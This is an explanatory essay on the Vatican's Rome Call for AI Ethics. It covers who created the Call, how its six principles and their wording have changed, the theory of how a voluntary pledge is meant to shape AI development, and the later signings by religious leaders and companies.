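# How the Pontifical Academy for Life expects the Rome Call to change artificial intelligence

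## What is the Rome Call and who is behind it?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short voluntary pledge about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies questions of human life and dignity, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government signed it with the Academy that day. By collecting signatures, the Academy hopes to build a movement of companies, governments and other organisations that will set the direction of the technology. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, explained this aim in the day's press release, now online as the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). He called the first signing "a starting point" and warned companies that joining would affect their costs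 and how they develop and distribute their products.

### The Academy and its people

John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994, and for most of its history it worked mainly on bioethics. Its views have shaped the Church's positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning (Kahn, *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, Fortune, 2020). Pope Leo XIV approved new statutes in February 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). Under them, the Academy's work is mainly scientific, and its members study problems, train people, publish and inform. The pope appoints the president and up to seventy ordinary members, who are experts in fields such as medicine, law and theology and need not be Catholic. The statutes give the Academy no power to make rules for companies or Catholics, so it has to work by persuading people.

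According to the Catholic news site Crux (2025), Paglia led the Pontifical Academy for Life from 2016 until he retired in 2025 at 80. The Washington Post (2024) reported that he was interested in taking the Academy beyond core issues such as stem cells.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, brought the technical knowledge. He had met Paglia as a twelve-year-old Boy Scout, when Paglia was a parish priest. Benanti studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University and joined the Franciscans in 1999, according to Horowitz (2024), in *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*. He dropped out of the engineering course, according to *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, an interview by the consulting firm Roland Berger, though reporters often describe him as an engineer by training. His *Curriculum vitae* (Benanti, 2022) lists degrees only in theology, ending with a 2012 doctorate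 on the cyborg and the human body. He now teaches moral theology and the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He coined the word "algorethics", for an ethics of algorithms, which appears in the Call. He told Roland Berger that he is a consultant, one of the professors the Holy See turns to with specific questions, and that the media are wrong to call him the pope's adviser.

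Renzo Pegoraro succeeded Paglia on 27 May 2025. He took a degree in medicine in 1985, became a priest in 1989 and went on to moral theology and bioethics, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025). He became the Academy's chancellor, effectively its second-in-command, in 2011, so he was there for the whole history of the Call. Pegoraro and Curzel's *Rome call for AI Ethics* (2023), which he wrote with a press officer of the foundation that promotes the Call, is one of the fuller insider accounts.

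### How the Call came about

The first link was between Benanti and Microsoft, whose officials heard him speak on AI ethics at the Italian Embassy to the Holy See. Horowitz dates the speech to 2017, the Washington Post to 2018. Benanti then told Paglia, "Look, something big is moving." Horowitz writes that Benanti's contacts at Microsoft soon asked him to help arrange a meeting between Pope Francis and Brad Smith, the company's president. But the editor of the Vatican newspaper writes in the Holy See's *Lettere dal direttore* that Paglia invited Smith. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have asked for the invitation.

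Smith met Francis in February 2019. The Catholic magazine America (2019) reported that he and Paglia told the pope about a 6,000-euro prize they would sponsor for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. The winner would present the dissertation at the Academy's general assembly a year later, which Smith also planned to attend.

Paglia also made official trips to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and to IBM's offices in New York. Microsoft, which later signed the Call, hosted the Academy's representatives during the drafting and gave them feedback, according to McCormick's Wall Street Journal report, *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). That feedback probably made the text more workable for people who build software. It also made the final version less likely to contain anything Microsoft would object to. Paglia said openly that the partnership grew out of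 his friendships with technology leaders. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) presented his remark alongside the charge of ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to polish a reputation or deter regulation without changing conduct.

The signing closed the Academy's 26th general assembly. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a theologian and member of the Academy, was in the audience and wrote about it in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*. For two days the members had sat through a dozen presentations on AI, ethics, health and law. Then they moved to a crowded auditorium near Saint Peter's, with the word "renAIssance" on a giant screen and technology executives on the stage. Francis was ill, so Paglia read out his speech. Five people signed:

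- Vincenzo Paglia, president, for the Academy
- Brad Smith, president, for Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president, for IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general, for the FAO
- Paola Pisano, minister for technological innovation, for the Italian government

David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, also spoke. He almost certainly did not sign the Call, although Kahn reported that he did. The press release lists him only as a participant in the ceremony, and Pegoraro and Curzel write of his "presence and endorsement".

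Google, Amazon and Facebook were absent. More companies signed in later years, as did leaders of many religions. Paglia told The Washington Post that he had refused a request to join from the Chinese company Huawei, because the Academy did not really know what Huawei's leaders think. The Rome Call contains no test for admission, which seems to depend on whether the Academy trusts an applicant's leaders.

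### Its standing in the Church, and the foundation

The Call ranks low among Church documents. Labrecque writes for AI and Faith that Church leaders led the project and later submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval, but that the Call is "not an official document" of the Academy. He credits it to a group of AI experts, only some of whom are Academy members.

The Academy's president, Vincenzo Paglia, sponsored and signed the Call, and the Vatican hosts the text on its website. Francis endorsed it, according to Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of "Rome Call AI" document* (2021). *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation*, a Reuters story published by Fox Business, reports that he backed it in the speech that Paglia read. In *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), Francis thanked the Academy for promoting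 "a shared ethics" through the Call. The most likely reading is that the pope approved of the Call without making it Church teaching.

Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal document (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Microsoft or a UN agency would be unlikely to sign one. The Rome Call, by contrast, quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and mentions neither God nor the Church, so a secular organisation can sign it without taking on any Catholic belief.

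In April 2021 Francis set up a non-profit, the RenAIssance Foundation, to promote the pledge. He did so at Paglia's request, according to *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021), by the Italian news agency ANSA. The foundation is based at the Academy and describes itself as an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, meaning that it belongs to the Academy and acts on its behalf. Benanti is its scientific director. Andrea Ciucci, a priest, is secretary general of both the foundation and the Academy, according to the foundation's news pages.

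The foundation has three tasks. It encourages ethical reflection on new technologies among scientists, clergy and business people. It works with states, international bodies, universities and companies to spread the Call. It also raises money for this work. Its tasks do not include checking whether signatories keep the pledge. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a meeting at the Vatican in October 2026, Leo XIV (2026) said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice are missing.

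### What the text contains

The signed text, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), is a few pages long. It has an introduction and three parts, which the Academy calls impact areas: ethics, education and rights.

The ethics part starts from the equal dignity of all human beings. Technical progress must include everyone, serve the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. Most of this is very general, but two requirements are more definite. Nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable, and people must be aware when they are interacting with a machine. The second requirement is perhaps the easiest in the document for an outsider to test, but it is not among the six principles.

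The education part covers new curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, lifelong learning, offline services for elderly people, and AI tools for people with disabilities. Much of this is a job for governments and schools, and it is less clear what a software company should do. In one example, after the Vatican asked IBM for help with universities, the company held an international meeting for them at Notre Dame, in Indiana, on giving AI ethics a bigger place in their teaching, according to The Washington Post.

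In its part on rights, the Rome Call describes values, principles and "in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable. It calls for new forms of regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition, and for developers to practise ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start. This part ends with the six principles.

The foundation's website carries a shorter version, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, and the two differ in more than length.

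| Principle | Text of 2020 | Website summary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | systems "must be understandable to all" |
| Responsibility, later accountability | those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | someone must always take responsibility "for what a machine does" |
| Inclusion | AI must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit and develop | systems must not discriminate against anyone |
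| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | systems "must not follow or create biases" |
| Reliability | systems "must be able to work reliably" | AI "must be reliable" |
| Security and privacy | systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | the same, in nearly the same words |

The website also words the commitment more strongly than the 2020 text. In 2020 the sponsors expressed "their desire to work together" to promote the ethical use of AI, as the six principles define it. On the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. Taken literally, a company could meet the 2020 commitment just by attending meetings, while the website's commitment also covers its products.

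The phrase "in principle" in the transparency requirement is ambiguous. It can mean "as a general rule", which would let a company keep an opaque system if it had a good reason. It can also mean "as a matter of principle", which sounds much stricter and is how Pegoraro and Curzel render it. The 2020 wording also doesn't specify to whom a system must be explainable, as Kahn pointed out on the day of the signing. A system's creators, its users and the people it affects need different explanations, and a signatory could satisfy the requirement with a diagnostic tool that only its own engineers can read.

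If AI must be "understandable to all", someone whose loan application a bank's software has rejected would have to be able to follow the reason. If the phrase also covers the inner workings of large neural networks, probably no company can comply, because even specialists struggle to interpret them. The 2020 Rome Call supports a milder reading in its section on rights, where it tentatively proposes a "duty of explanation" that covers a system's purpose, its criteria and the logic behind its decisions. A company could meet that duty, but it would have to write a plain account of every system that makes decisions about people.

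The change from responsibility to accountability shifts the duty from how people work to answering for what happens afterwards. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that misses a tumour, under the 2020 wording the supplier and the hospital could both say, perhaps correctly, that they had acted carefully and openly. Under the summary, somebody would have to answer for the missed tumour even then. The summary doesn't specify whether that is the supplier, the hospital or the doctor, and it doesn't mention compensation. The new label may have begun as a matter of translation, since the Italian word *responsabilità* covers both ideas, but translation alone doesn't explain the new definition.

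The inclusion principle became less demanding. The older wording calls on signatories to consider everyone's needs and spread the benefits, which might mean building products for people who cannot pay much. A company can satisfy the newer wording by making sure its existing products do not discriminate.

The principle's name changed to "accountability" before its definition changed. Pegoraro and Curzel already used the new name with something close to the old definition in an article apparently written by the autumn of 2022, since they describe a signing at the end of that October as still to come. By January 2023 GeekWire was also listing "accountability" among the six principles. The signed text seems to have stayed the same. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), a copy in circulation in October 2024, still has the 2020 wording in its ethics part. The website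 version therefore probably explains the pledge rather than amends it, and a signatory that prefers the milder duties can point to the document it signed.

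## How is signing a pledge supposed to change AI?

Neither Paglia nor Benanti seems to have written down the whole chain that leads from a signature to different software. Between them, though, they have described most of it in speeches and interviews, and the Call's website supplies the rest. Put together, their theory of change (an account of the steps by which an action should produce its intended result) runs like this:

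1. Organisations that are big and respected enough to influence others sign the Call.
2. They start to discuss AI in a shared moral vocabulary.
3. They apply the six principles while they design their products.
4. They persuade partners to sign too.
5. The principles become ordinary practice, and nobody needs the pledge any more.

People at the Academy have stated each of the five steps, but they say much less about why one step should lead to the next, and most of those connections are inference.

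### From a signature to ordinary practice

The first two steps go back to the day of the launch. In his remarks, on the Rome Call's *Speeches* page, Paglia spoke of building a movement and hoped the text would help develop "a common language" for interpreting "everything that is human". That aim is very broad, and the theory needs something narrower. Presumably a Microsoft engineer, an FAO official and a bishop have to mean the same thing by "transparency" before any of them can complain that another has fallen short of it. The two wordings of that principle suggest they do not yet agree on its meaning.

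Paglia's warning about costs matters to the theory because outsiders have little reason to believe a pledge that costs nothing. But he didn't say how much signing would cost or how any particular product would change.

Pegoraro and Curzel divide the first partners into three kinds. Institutions bring the values, technology companies build the solutions, and political partners set limits on how people use and manage digital technology. In 2020 the institutions were presumably the Academy and the FAO, the companies were Microsoft and IBM, and the political partner was the Italian government. On this account, the movement had a role for regulators from the start and did not rely on companies' self-restraint alone.

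Benanti's reason for companies to accept the costs is that he expects an ethical foundation for AI to create far more value than the pursuit of profit alone. When Cisco interviewed him about its own signing in 2024, he said that the Call is "not about evaluation or compliance" and described it as a voluntary "offer of value". He compared it to Central Park. New York acquired land that developers could have built on, and the park now adds a great deal of value to the surrounding area and the city.

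The comparison shows that restraint can be profitable, but it doesn't quite fit a voluntary pledge, because a public authority acquired the land and the developers did not offer it up. Like the developers, a company that drops a profitable but intrusive product loses the income, while the whole industry, including rivals that gave up nothing, benefits from a more trusted technology. This is probably why recruitment matters. If all the main competitors sign and keep their word, none of them loses customers to the others. Google, Amazon and Facebook were missing from the first signing, so it fell far short of that.

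Companies also have a more direct incentive, which is public trust. John Kelly of IBM said at the launch that society would trust AI more once people saw that its development relied on ethical principles. Cisco's research found that 60% of consumers had already lost trust in organisations because of their use of AI. A company that wins back some of that trust benefits from its spending, although good publicity might achieve the same result for less money.

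The weakest link is probably the one between the executive who signs and the engineers who write the code. Benanti told Roland Berger that companies "might mandate their engineers to take ethics classes". In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*, he suggests, more practically, that programmers who publish code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, add a folder of ethical documentation. The author of an image-recognition program could state there, for instance, that nobody should use it to pilot an attack drone. The folder couldn't stop anyone from doing so, but outsiders could at least read it.

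In *Father Paolo Benanti*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, Brad Smith of Microsoft interviewed Benanti and called the Rome Call a "north star". He said that no single document will answer every question, especially about implementation. Benanti seems to agree. In *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he says that the Call is "like a cultural movement" and that making it operational is a very different matter.

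He gave Tews and Cisco the same measure of success. "Paradoxically, the best outcome will be when the Call is not needed anymore," he told Cisco, when it can disappear without anyone noticing. This makes sense as an ideal but is hard to use as a test, because the Call would also disappear unnoticed if companies simply lost interest. Someone would have to look at the products to tell which had happened.

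### What an organisation must do to join

The website sets conditions for joining that the signed text lacks. According to the Rome Call's *Join Us* page, a candidate should have the size, credibility and impact to give AI ethics "a decisive acceleration" in an important sector such as health, education or food safety. It should be in a position to lead the international debate. It should have shown over time, by concrete actions, that it wants to invest in AI ethics, and it should have done nothing incompatible with the principles. An organisation that joins then has to:

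- make concrete commitments to apply the principles
- promote them in its own field, and involve partners as potential signatories
- report on what it has done, in a transparent and accountable way
- give the Call visibility

In return it gets official membership, a place in a network and a mention on the website.

These conditions require every new signatory to recruit others. But if the foundation admits only organisations that already take AI ethics seriously, the ones that join will have the least to change. Cisco, for example, says it already had six principles for AI, "largely aligned" with the Call's. Signing may still have helped the people inside Cisco who cared about those principles, but most of the change would have to come from suppliers, customers and rivals who follow its example.

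The duty to report seems to conflict with Benanti's remark about evaluation and compliance. Perhaps signatories are meant to report to one another and the public, without anyone evaluating the reports. The page gives no deadline or format for reporting, and no penalty for failing to do it. A company's listing on a website run from the Vatican also looks rather like an endorsement, although Benanti told Roland Berger that "we are not giving anyone a stamp of approval".

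### Algorethics and ethics by design

Benanti's word "algorethics" has at least two meanings. One is an ethics for the people who make and use algorithms. The 2020 text defines it as "the ethical use of AI" according to the six principles, and Paglia defines it as "ethics in the design of the algorithms" behind AI in a statement from the Holy See Press Office (2024). Another, more technical meaning is Benanti's own. He told Roland Berger that only people can perceive a moral value, while machines work on numbers, so algorethics depends on whether people can turn moral value "into something calculable".

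The corresponding practice is ethics by design. Benanti told Smith where he got the idea that early choices matter. A professor took him to see a highway out of Manhattan and asked what he saw, and the right answer was concrete and asphalt. He later read about Robert Moses, who planned the city's parkways and reportedly built the bridges so that public transport couldn't use the roads. Historians dispute that story, but the lesson Benanti drew doesn't depend on it. An engineer can distribute power among people before anyone uses what the engineer builds. He makes the same point about software, where whoever writes the condition in an "if this, then that" statement is settling a question of values as well as numbers.

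On the Notre Dame-IBM podcast, he gave three examples. The simplest is a self-driving car that adjusts its driving to how nervous its passenger is, since a style that bores a Roman might terrify someone else. Another is an insulin pump that calculates a confidence level for its data and calls in a doctor when that level drops below a threshold. The third is a machine that grants or refuses loans.

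In that example Benanti asks a bank for 5,000 dollars and the software refuses. Neither a bare "no" nor a table of 5,000 pieces of data would help him. But if the software also shows that he would have got the loan with 2,000 dollars in his account, and he has 2,500, he knows the data are wrong and can ask the manager to check them. If it shows that he would have got the loan with a different zip code, he has found a bias.

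Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It identifies a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have reversed the decision. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the system works, so a bank could offer such explanations even for fairly opaque software. This is perhaps the most usable thing Benanti has said about transparency. But an applicant can only spot faults that show up in his own case. The software might ignore zip codes but use shopping habits that differ between neighbourhoods, with much the same result. Someone would have to compare whole groups to find that out.

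Pianca (2023) objects that people who attribute an ethics to algorithms confuse an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, with a computer program, which is an applied one. Benanti would probably concede much of this. He says that ethics belongs to human beings, and that people write the new chapter of ethics that machines then execute, but people still have to decide what to write.

### Two fair ways to lend

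A made-up example shows how hard that can be. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The bank has enough money for 120 loans, and its software can, unrealistically, identify exactly who would repay.

| | Approve exactly those who would repay | Approve 60 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 80 | 60 |
| Loans to group B | 40 | 60 |
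| Good borrowers refused | none | 20, all in group A |
| Loans that end in default | none | 20, all in group B |

Either policy can be considered impartial. Under the first, the bank treats everyone who would repay alike, regardless of group. But people in group A are twice as likely to get a loan, and if group B is poorer because of past discrimination, the bank prolongs that disadvantage. Under the second, both groups get the same number of loans, but the bank turns down 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 20 in group B who will default, which may hurt them more than a refusal.

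If two groups repay loans at different rates, a bank that approves exactly the people who would repay cannot approve the same share of each group. Better data or a better model wouldn't help, because the bank's predictions are already correct. Under the impartiality principle, signatories must not "create or act according to bias", but the principle doesn't specify which of the two policies is biased. Two banks could sign the Call, choose opposite policies and both sincerely report that they had kept the principle.

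The first policy seems to do better on Benanti's zip-code test. Under the second, an honest explanation to the 20 refused borrowers in group A would be that they would have got the loan as members of group B, which is very like the answer he calls a bias. But he probably wouldn't treat the test as decisive. In *Paolo Benanti*, an interview with Navalpotro (2026), he says that a bias can also be a "systematic preference" and that some of these are welcome, so people have to decide which patterns to keep. A self-driving car that learns from Madrid's drivers should copy their habit of stopping at red lights, but not a habit of braking late for children, whom drivers see later than adults.

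He doesn't seem to have discussed the lending dilemma. The closest he comes to a reply is in ThinkND's *RISE AI, Part 6*, a recorded conversation about accountability at the University of Notre Dame. He argues there that people can't make values universal. Moral norms have exceptions, and he, as a Catholic, holds marriage in high regard but isn't married. He thinks people can share a small set of workable principles for resolving conflicts, for example that a car should minimise the damage if it can't avoid an accident. An interdisciplinary committee would then agree on a workable threshold for each use.

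Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who shared the stage with him, added that engineers can build in a principle only if the committee agrees on a way to measure it, because algorithms need a metric.

For the bank, this means a committee would choose between the two policies and engineers would code its choice. That is sensible, but it leaves the moral decision to the committee, and the Call has no rule about who sits on it. A committee of the bank's managers might well decide differently from one that included rejected applicants.

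Benanti's favourite example raises another problem for ethics by design. The same image-recognition software can pick out mouldy coffee beans in a roastery or choose which patients an emergency room treats first. The ethical question arises where somebody uses the software, and its makers may know nothing about that use. At Notre Dame he said that a way to involve the deployer in accountability is missing. Microsoft and IBM sell general tools to many other organisations, so their care in design can cover only part of the risk. The sponsors anticipated this to some extent, since the 2020 text extends responsibility "from design through to distribution and use". But for the theory to work, the organisations that use the tools, such as hospitals and banks, would have to adopt the principles too.

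### What the Academy wants from the law

*Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms* (Piccione, 2023) reports Paglia's view that algorethics should serve as "an orientation and guide" and not as "an instrument of containment". Pegoraro and Curzel use almost the same words. Such descriptions from the Academy's people can make algorethics sound like an alternative to law, but Paglia was describing the role of ethics, which leaves room for law to provide containment.

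The 2020 text asks for law, but cautiously. The sponsors thought legal regulations indispensable in some "cases" but did not specify which, and facial recognition is their only example of a technology that calls for "new forms of regulation". They wanted such regulation to promote "transparency and compliance with ethical principles", and so to support the principles rather than replace them.

They also left open whether the "duty of explanation" should be a legal duty. If a legislature imposed it, a bank would have to give every refused applicant something like Benanti's answer about the account balance, even if it had not signed the Rome Call.

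The phrase "new forms of regulation" is so loose that it might even include industry standards without penalties. That looseness probably made it easier for two technology companies and a government to sign the same document. Still, a company that cited the Call to argue against all regulation would be contradicting what it had signed. Pegoraro and Curzel call the EU's data protection law "a good starting point" and think AI needs specific regulation to protect people's right to know what happens to them and their data.

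Benanti paired ethics with governance before the Call existed. Pegoraro and Curzel cite his 2018 book on algorethics and "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, for the view that society needs both an ethics of algorithms and governance of them. He often compares rules for AI to seat belts and traffic rules, which prevent accidents without stopping cars from improving. He told the Associated Press in early 2024 that regulating AI shouldn't mean limiting its development, but keeping it compatible with the "fragile system that is democracy". At Notre Dame he defined accountability as "a promise enforced by the law", which is much stronger than anything in the Call.

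Some of his ideas for new rules are fairly specific. He suggested to Tews that people may need a "cognitive right" to know when a machine tends to influence their behaviour. Someone with diabetes might gladly accept a system that keeps reminding them about insulin, but be less willing to accept one that steers their choice of home or job. At Notre Dame he worried about products that change after they go on sale. Airport staff can ban knives because a knife stays a knife, but a carmaker can change what a car does with a software update. He wondered about a "hard guardrail" to stop a product from becoming a different class of product.

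His advisory work has informed his view of what law can and can't do. He chairs an Italian government commission on AI and journalism, and he asked Navalpotro why a court can try a newspaper's editor while nobody is accountable for the algorithm that chooses what people read on a social network. He also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, formed in October 2023. He told Roland Berger that its members could draft an ideal set of rules for the world, but "we have no solution" for enforcing them. Every country has its autonomy, he said, markets and money have power, and there are no global police.

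The best argument for a pledge may be that it can build agreement, which can later become law. In the Capgemini Research Institute's *Discussion with Father Paolo Benanti*, Benanti accepts that the Church cannot set international regulations, but says it can encourage an ethical culture and help people find areas of agreement. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British comparative law institute BIICL, traces the transparency and accountability requirements in the EU's AI Act to voluntary guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019. The Rome Call could influence legislation in the same way through its political partners, but this is an inference. Paglia and Benanti talk far more about changing a culture than about drafting laws.

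## Did the Call turn from companies to religions, and why?

The Academy sought signatures from religious leaders as well as companies, not instead of them. Its first partners, in February 2020, were two technology companies, a UN agency and a government. By July 2024 it was collecting signatures from Buddhist, Shinto and Sikh leaders in Hiroshima. But companies kept joining. Cisco signed between two of the religious ceremonies, and Qualcomm and Salesforce signed after the last of them.

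| Date | Who signed |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | Microsoft, IBM, the FAO and the Italian government, with the Academy |
| 27 October 2022 | Eight universities |
| 10 January 2023 | Jewish and Muslim representatives |
| 24 April 2024 | Cisco |
| 30 April 2024 | Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, for the Church of England |
| 10 July 2024 | Sixteen religious leaders at Hiroshima |
| 13 June 2025 | Qualcomm |
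| 27 October 2025 | Salesforce |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | Five smaller organisations, by the dates on the Call's website |

The eight universities signed the Call at a Notre Dame summit that 36 universities attended, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The eight include Catholic universities, such as Notre Dame, and secular ones, such as Chuo University in Japan and the universities of Florida and Johannesburg. The Call therefore had secular signatories in Asia and Africa before the first interfaith ceremony.

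The Call probably seems to have turned from companies to religions because of a long gap between company signatures. Cisco signed more than four years after Microsoft and IBM, the only other technology companies named in the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). The Academy still seems to have been interested in companies during those years. Pegoraro, then chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, and Curzel list Oracle and Facebook among the organisations where the Call had circulated in its first two years. The foundation did not include either company when it later named the technology leaders that had signed, so apparently neither did.

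The RenAIssance Foundation lists new organisations by date rather than type, so counting all the signatories by type is hard. The ceremonies in the table account for about nineteen religious signatories, eight universities and five large technology companies. Smaller organisations join with less ceremony. The latest five include a Catholic school in Dallas, a Shia Muslim association and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. The foundation lists individual supporters separately, in *Endorsers of the Rome Call*, which has nineteen names, more than half from universities.

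Religions have therefore joined the companies without replacing them, and the Academy still needs both. In *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, De Persis (2025) wrote that the foundation welcomed Qualcomm, which designs chips, as "a key technology partner". When Salesforce, which sells business software, signed fifteen months after Hiroshima, Pegoraro said that such companies were "ideally positioned to develop concrete solutions" because of their resources and expertise. Religious leaders cannot build ethics into a company's AI, but Pegoraro adds in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) that a company like Salesforce can do so from the design stage.

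### The Vatican, January 2023

The RenAIssance Foundation, the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace held the first interfaith signing at the Vatican. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, an Islamic scholar, founded the forum in 2014 under the patronage of the United Arab Emirates' foreign minister. According to the FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz spoke for the Chief Rabbinate. Sheikh Abdallah sent a video message, and his secretary general, Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, attended.

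After Benanti gave a lecture on algorethics, the religious leaders signed the Rome Call, and they later presented a joint declaration of their own. Even this event was partly for companies, since Microsoft, IBM and the FAO sent senior representatives, who reaffirmed their commitment after an audience with the pope.

At the audience, Francis (2023) said in *The life and future of a human being must not be left* that he was pleased the organisers wanted to involve other religions too. He hoped this would make algorethics more present in public debate and "also in the development of technical solutions". Nobody else at the event seems to have linked religious signatures to software so directly, though he didn't explain how the signatures would influence the software. He gave the example of asylum, saying it was not acceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm.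 That is mainly a demand on governments, which choose whether to use such software.

### Hiroshima, July 2024

Paglia announced at the Vatican that leaders of Eastern religions would sign the Call in Japan in July 2023. Pegoraro and Curzel expected a ceremony in Tokyo at the end of 2023. The ceremony took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, with a fourth organiser, the Japanese branch of the interfaith network Religions for Peace.

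The organisers chose Hiroshima mainly as a symbol. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) says that no other city "bears witness to the consequences of destructive technology" in the same way. Hiroshima also had a more recent connection with AI policy. The G7 countries had met there in May 2023, as a welcome letter to participants from Religions for Peace Japan (2024) noted, and had begun talks on AI rules known as the Hiroshima AI Process. An Emirati newspaper report, Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI* (2024), presents the conference as part of that process. This probably overstates the link, since the process belongs to governments.

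More than 150 people from thirteen countries came. They listened to a survivor of the atomic bomb and laid wreaths, then walked to the signing ceremony in the Peace Memorial Park. The new signatories included the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, leaders of Shinto sects and the secretary general of the Bahá'í International Community, according to AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024). The Holy See Press Office counted eleven religions at the event, presumably including Christianity, Judaism and Islam, whose leaders had signed before and came again.

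It is not quite clear which version of the Rome Call the sixteen newcomers had in mind when they signed it. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) presents the 2020 wording and the stricter website summary one after the other, as if they were a single text. AFP quoted only the summary when it described what signatories agree to.

The organisers also issued a separate document, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*. It bases the religious leaders' commitment on the Golden Rule, shared by many faiths, of not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. Most of the appeal is about war. The leaders called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts and the abolition of nuclear weapons, and warned that states might leave the use of these weapons to AI. In *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting*, Francis (2024) asked for a ban on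 lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He also said that recognising what peoples and religions can contribute to "the regulation of artificial intelligence" was key to the meeting's success.

### Benanti's addendum on generative AI

When the Academy and its partners wrote the Call, few people outside the field had used software that generates text or images. Benanti brought the six principles up to date in a short addendum, which he presented on the first day at Hiroshima. (Some reports confuse it with the appeal.) The text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, gives three of the principles a noticeably new meaning:

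- **Transparency:** every user must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, however realistic it is.
- **Accountability:** there should be standards to certify where digital content comes from, and a reliable way to trace its history.
- **Inclusion:** generative tools must respect the world's different cultures, traditions and languages.

Transparency here means labelling what a system produces, whereas in 2020 it meant explaining the system itself. A company can label output without understanding how its own model works. An image generator, for example, could put a visible mark on every picture and attach a signed record of its origin to the file, though anyone could crop out the mark or lose the record by taking a screenshot. Text is harder to label, because the label disappears when someone copies the words into an email. Outsiders could still check whether a product labels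 its output, whereas they can't check compliance with most of the Call.

The other three principles change less. Generated content must not perpetuate or amplify existing biases, and the addendum calls for attention to robustness, security and privacy without specifying how much is enough.

It isn't clear whom the addendum binds. Announcing the event, the Holy See Press Office promised that the addendum would become "an integral part" of the Rome Call. But when Salesforce, which sells generative AI, signed in 2025, the foundation listed the six principles and didn't mention the addendum. A company that signed in 2020 could reasonably say it never agreed to label anything.

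### How a religious signature could reach a developer

The organisers have several reasons for wanting religious signatures, and different people stress different ones. They say much less about how a religious leader's signature would affect the engineers who build AI.

Pegoraro and Curzel wanted to move away from "a purely Western model" and towards values that different cultures share. This could matter in practice because developers choose which languages to train a system on and who tests it. Suppose a Hindu family asks a chatbot about funeral rites. If its makers trained it mostly on English text, the advice may be poor, and the makers may never find out. Hindu organisations could supply better material and people to test the answers. The organisers come closest to this in the addendum's demand on inclusion, but they don't mention any such arrangement there.

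The religions of Asia also had little visible effect on the Call. Their leaders signed principles that others had written four years earlier, and Benanti, a Catholic friar, presented the addendum the day before the ceremony. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, sees the text's neutrality as a strength. In Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), she says that it isn't written from one religion's point of view and that its values are common to many. She is probably right, and this neutrality helps explain why so many could sign. But a Western developer is unlikely to learn much about other cultures from a text that leaders of many religions could sign unchanged.

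Another argument for involving religions is that they reach believers. The Holy See Press Office cited a Pew Research Center finding that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religion. It concluded that the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet", since leaders of "all major religions" had signed. That doesn't follow, because most believers had no say in the signing and have probably never heard of the Call. But a priest or imam could tell a congregation about it, whose members are also customers, voters and employees. In 2023 Paglia made the more modest claim that the joint signature would "raise global awareness" of the need for ethical approaches to AI in areas such as education and health.

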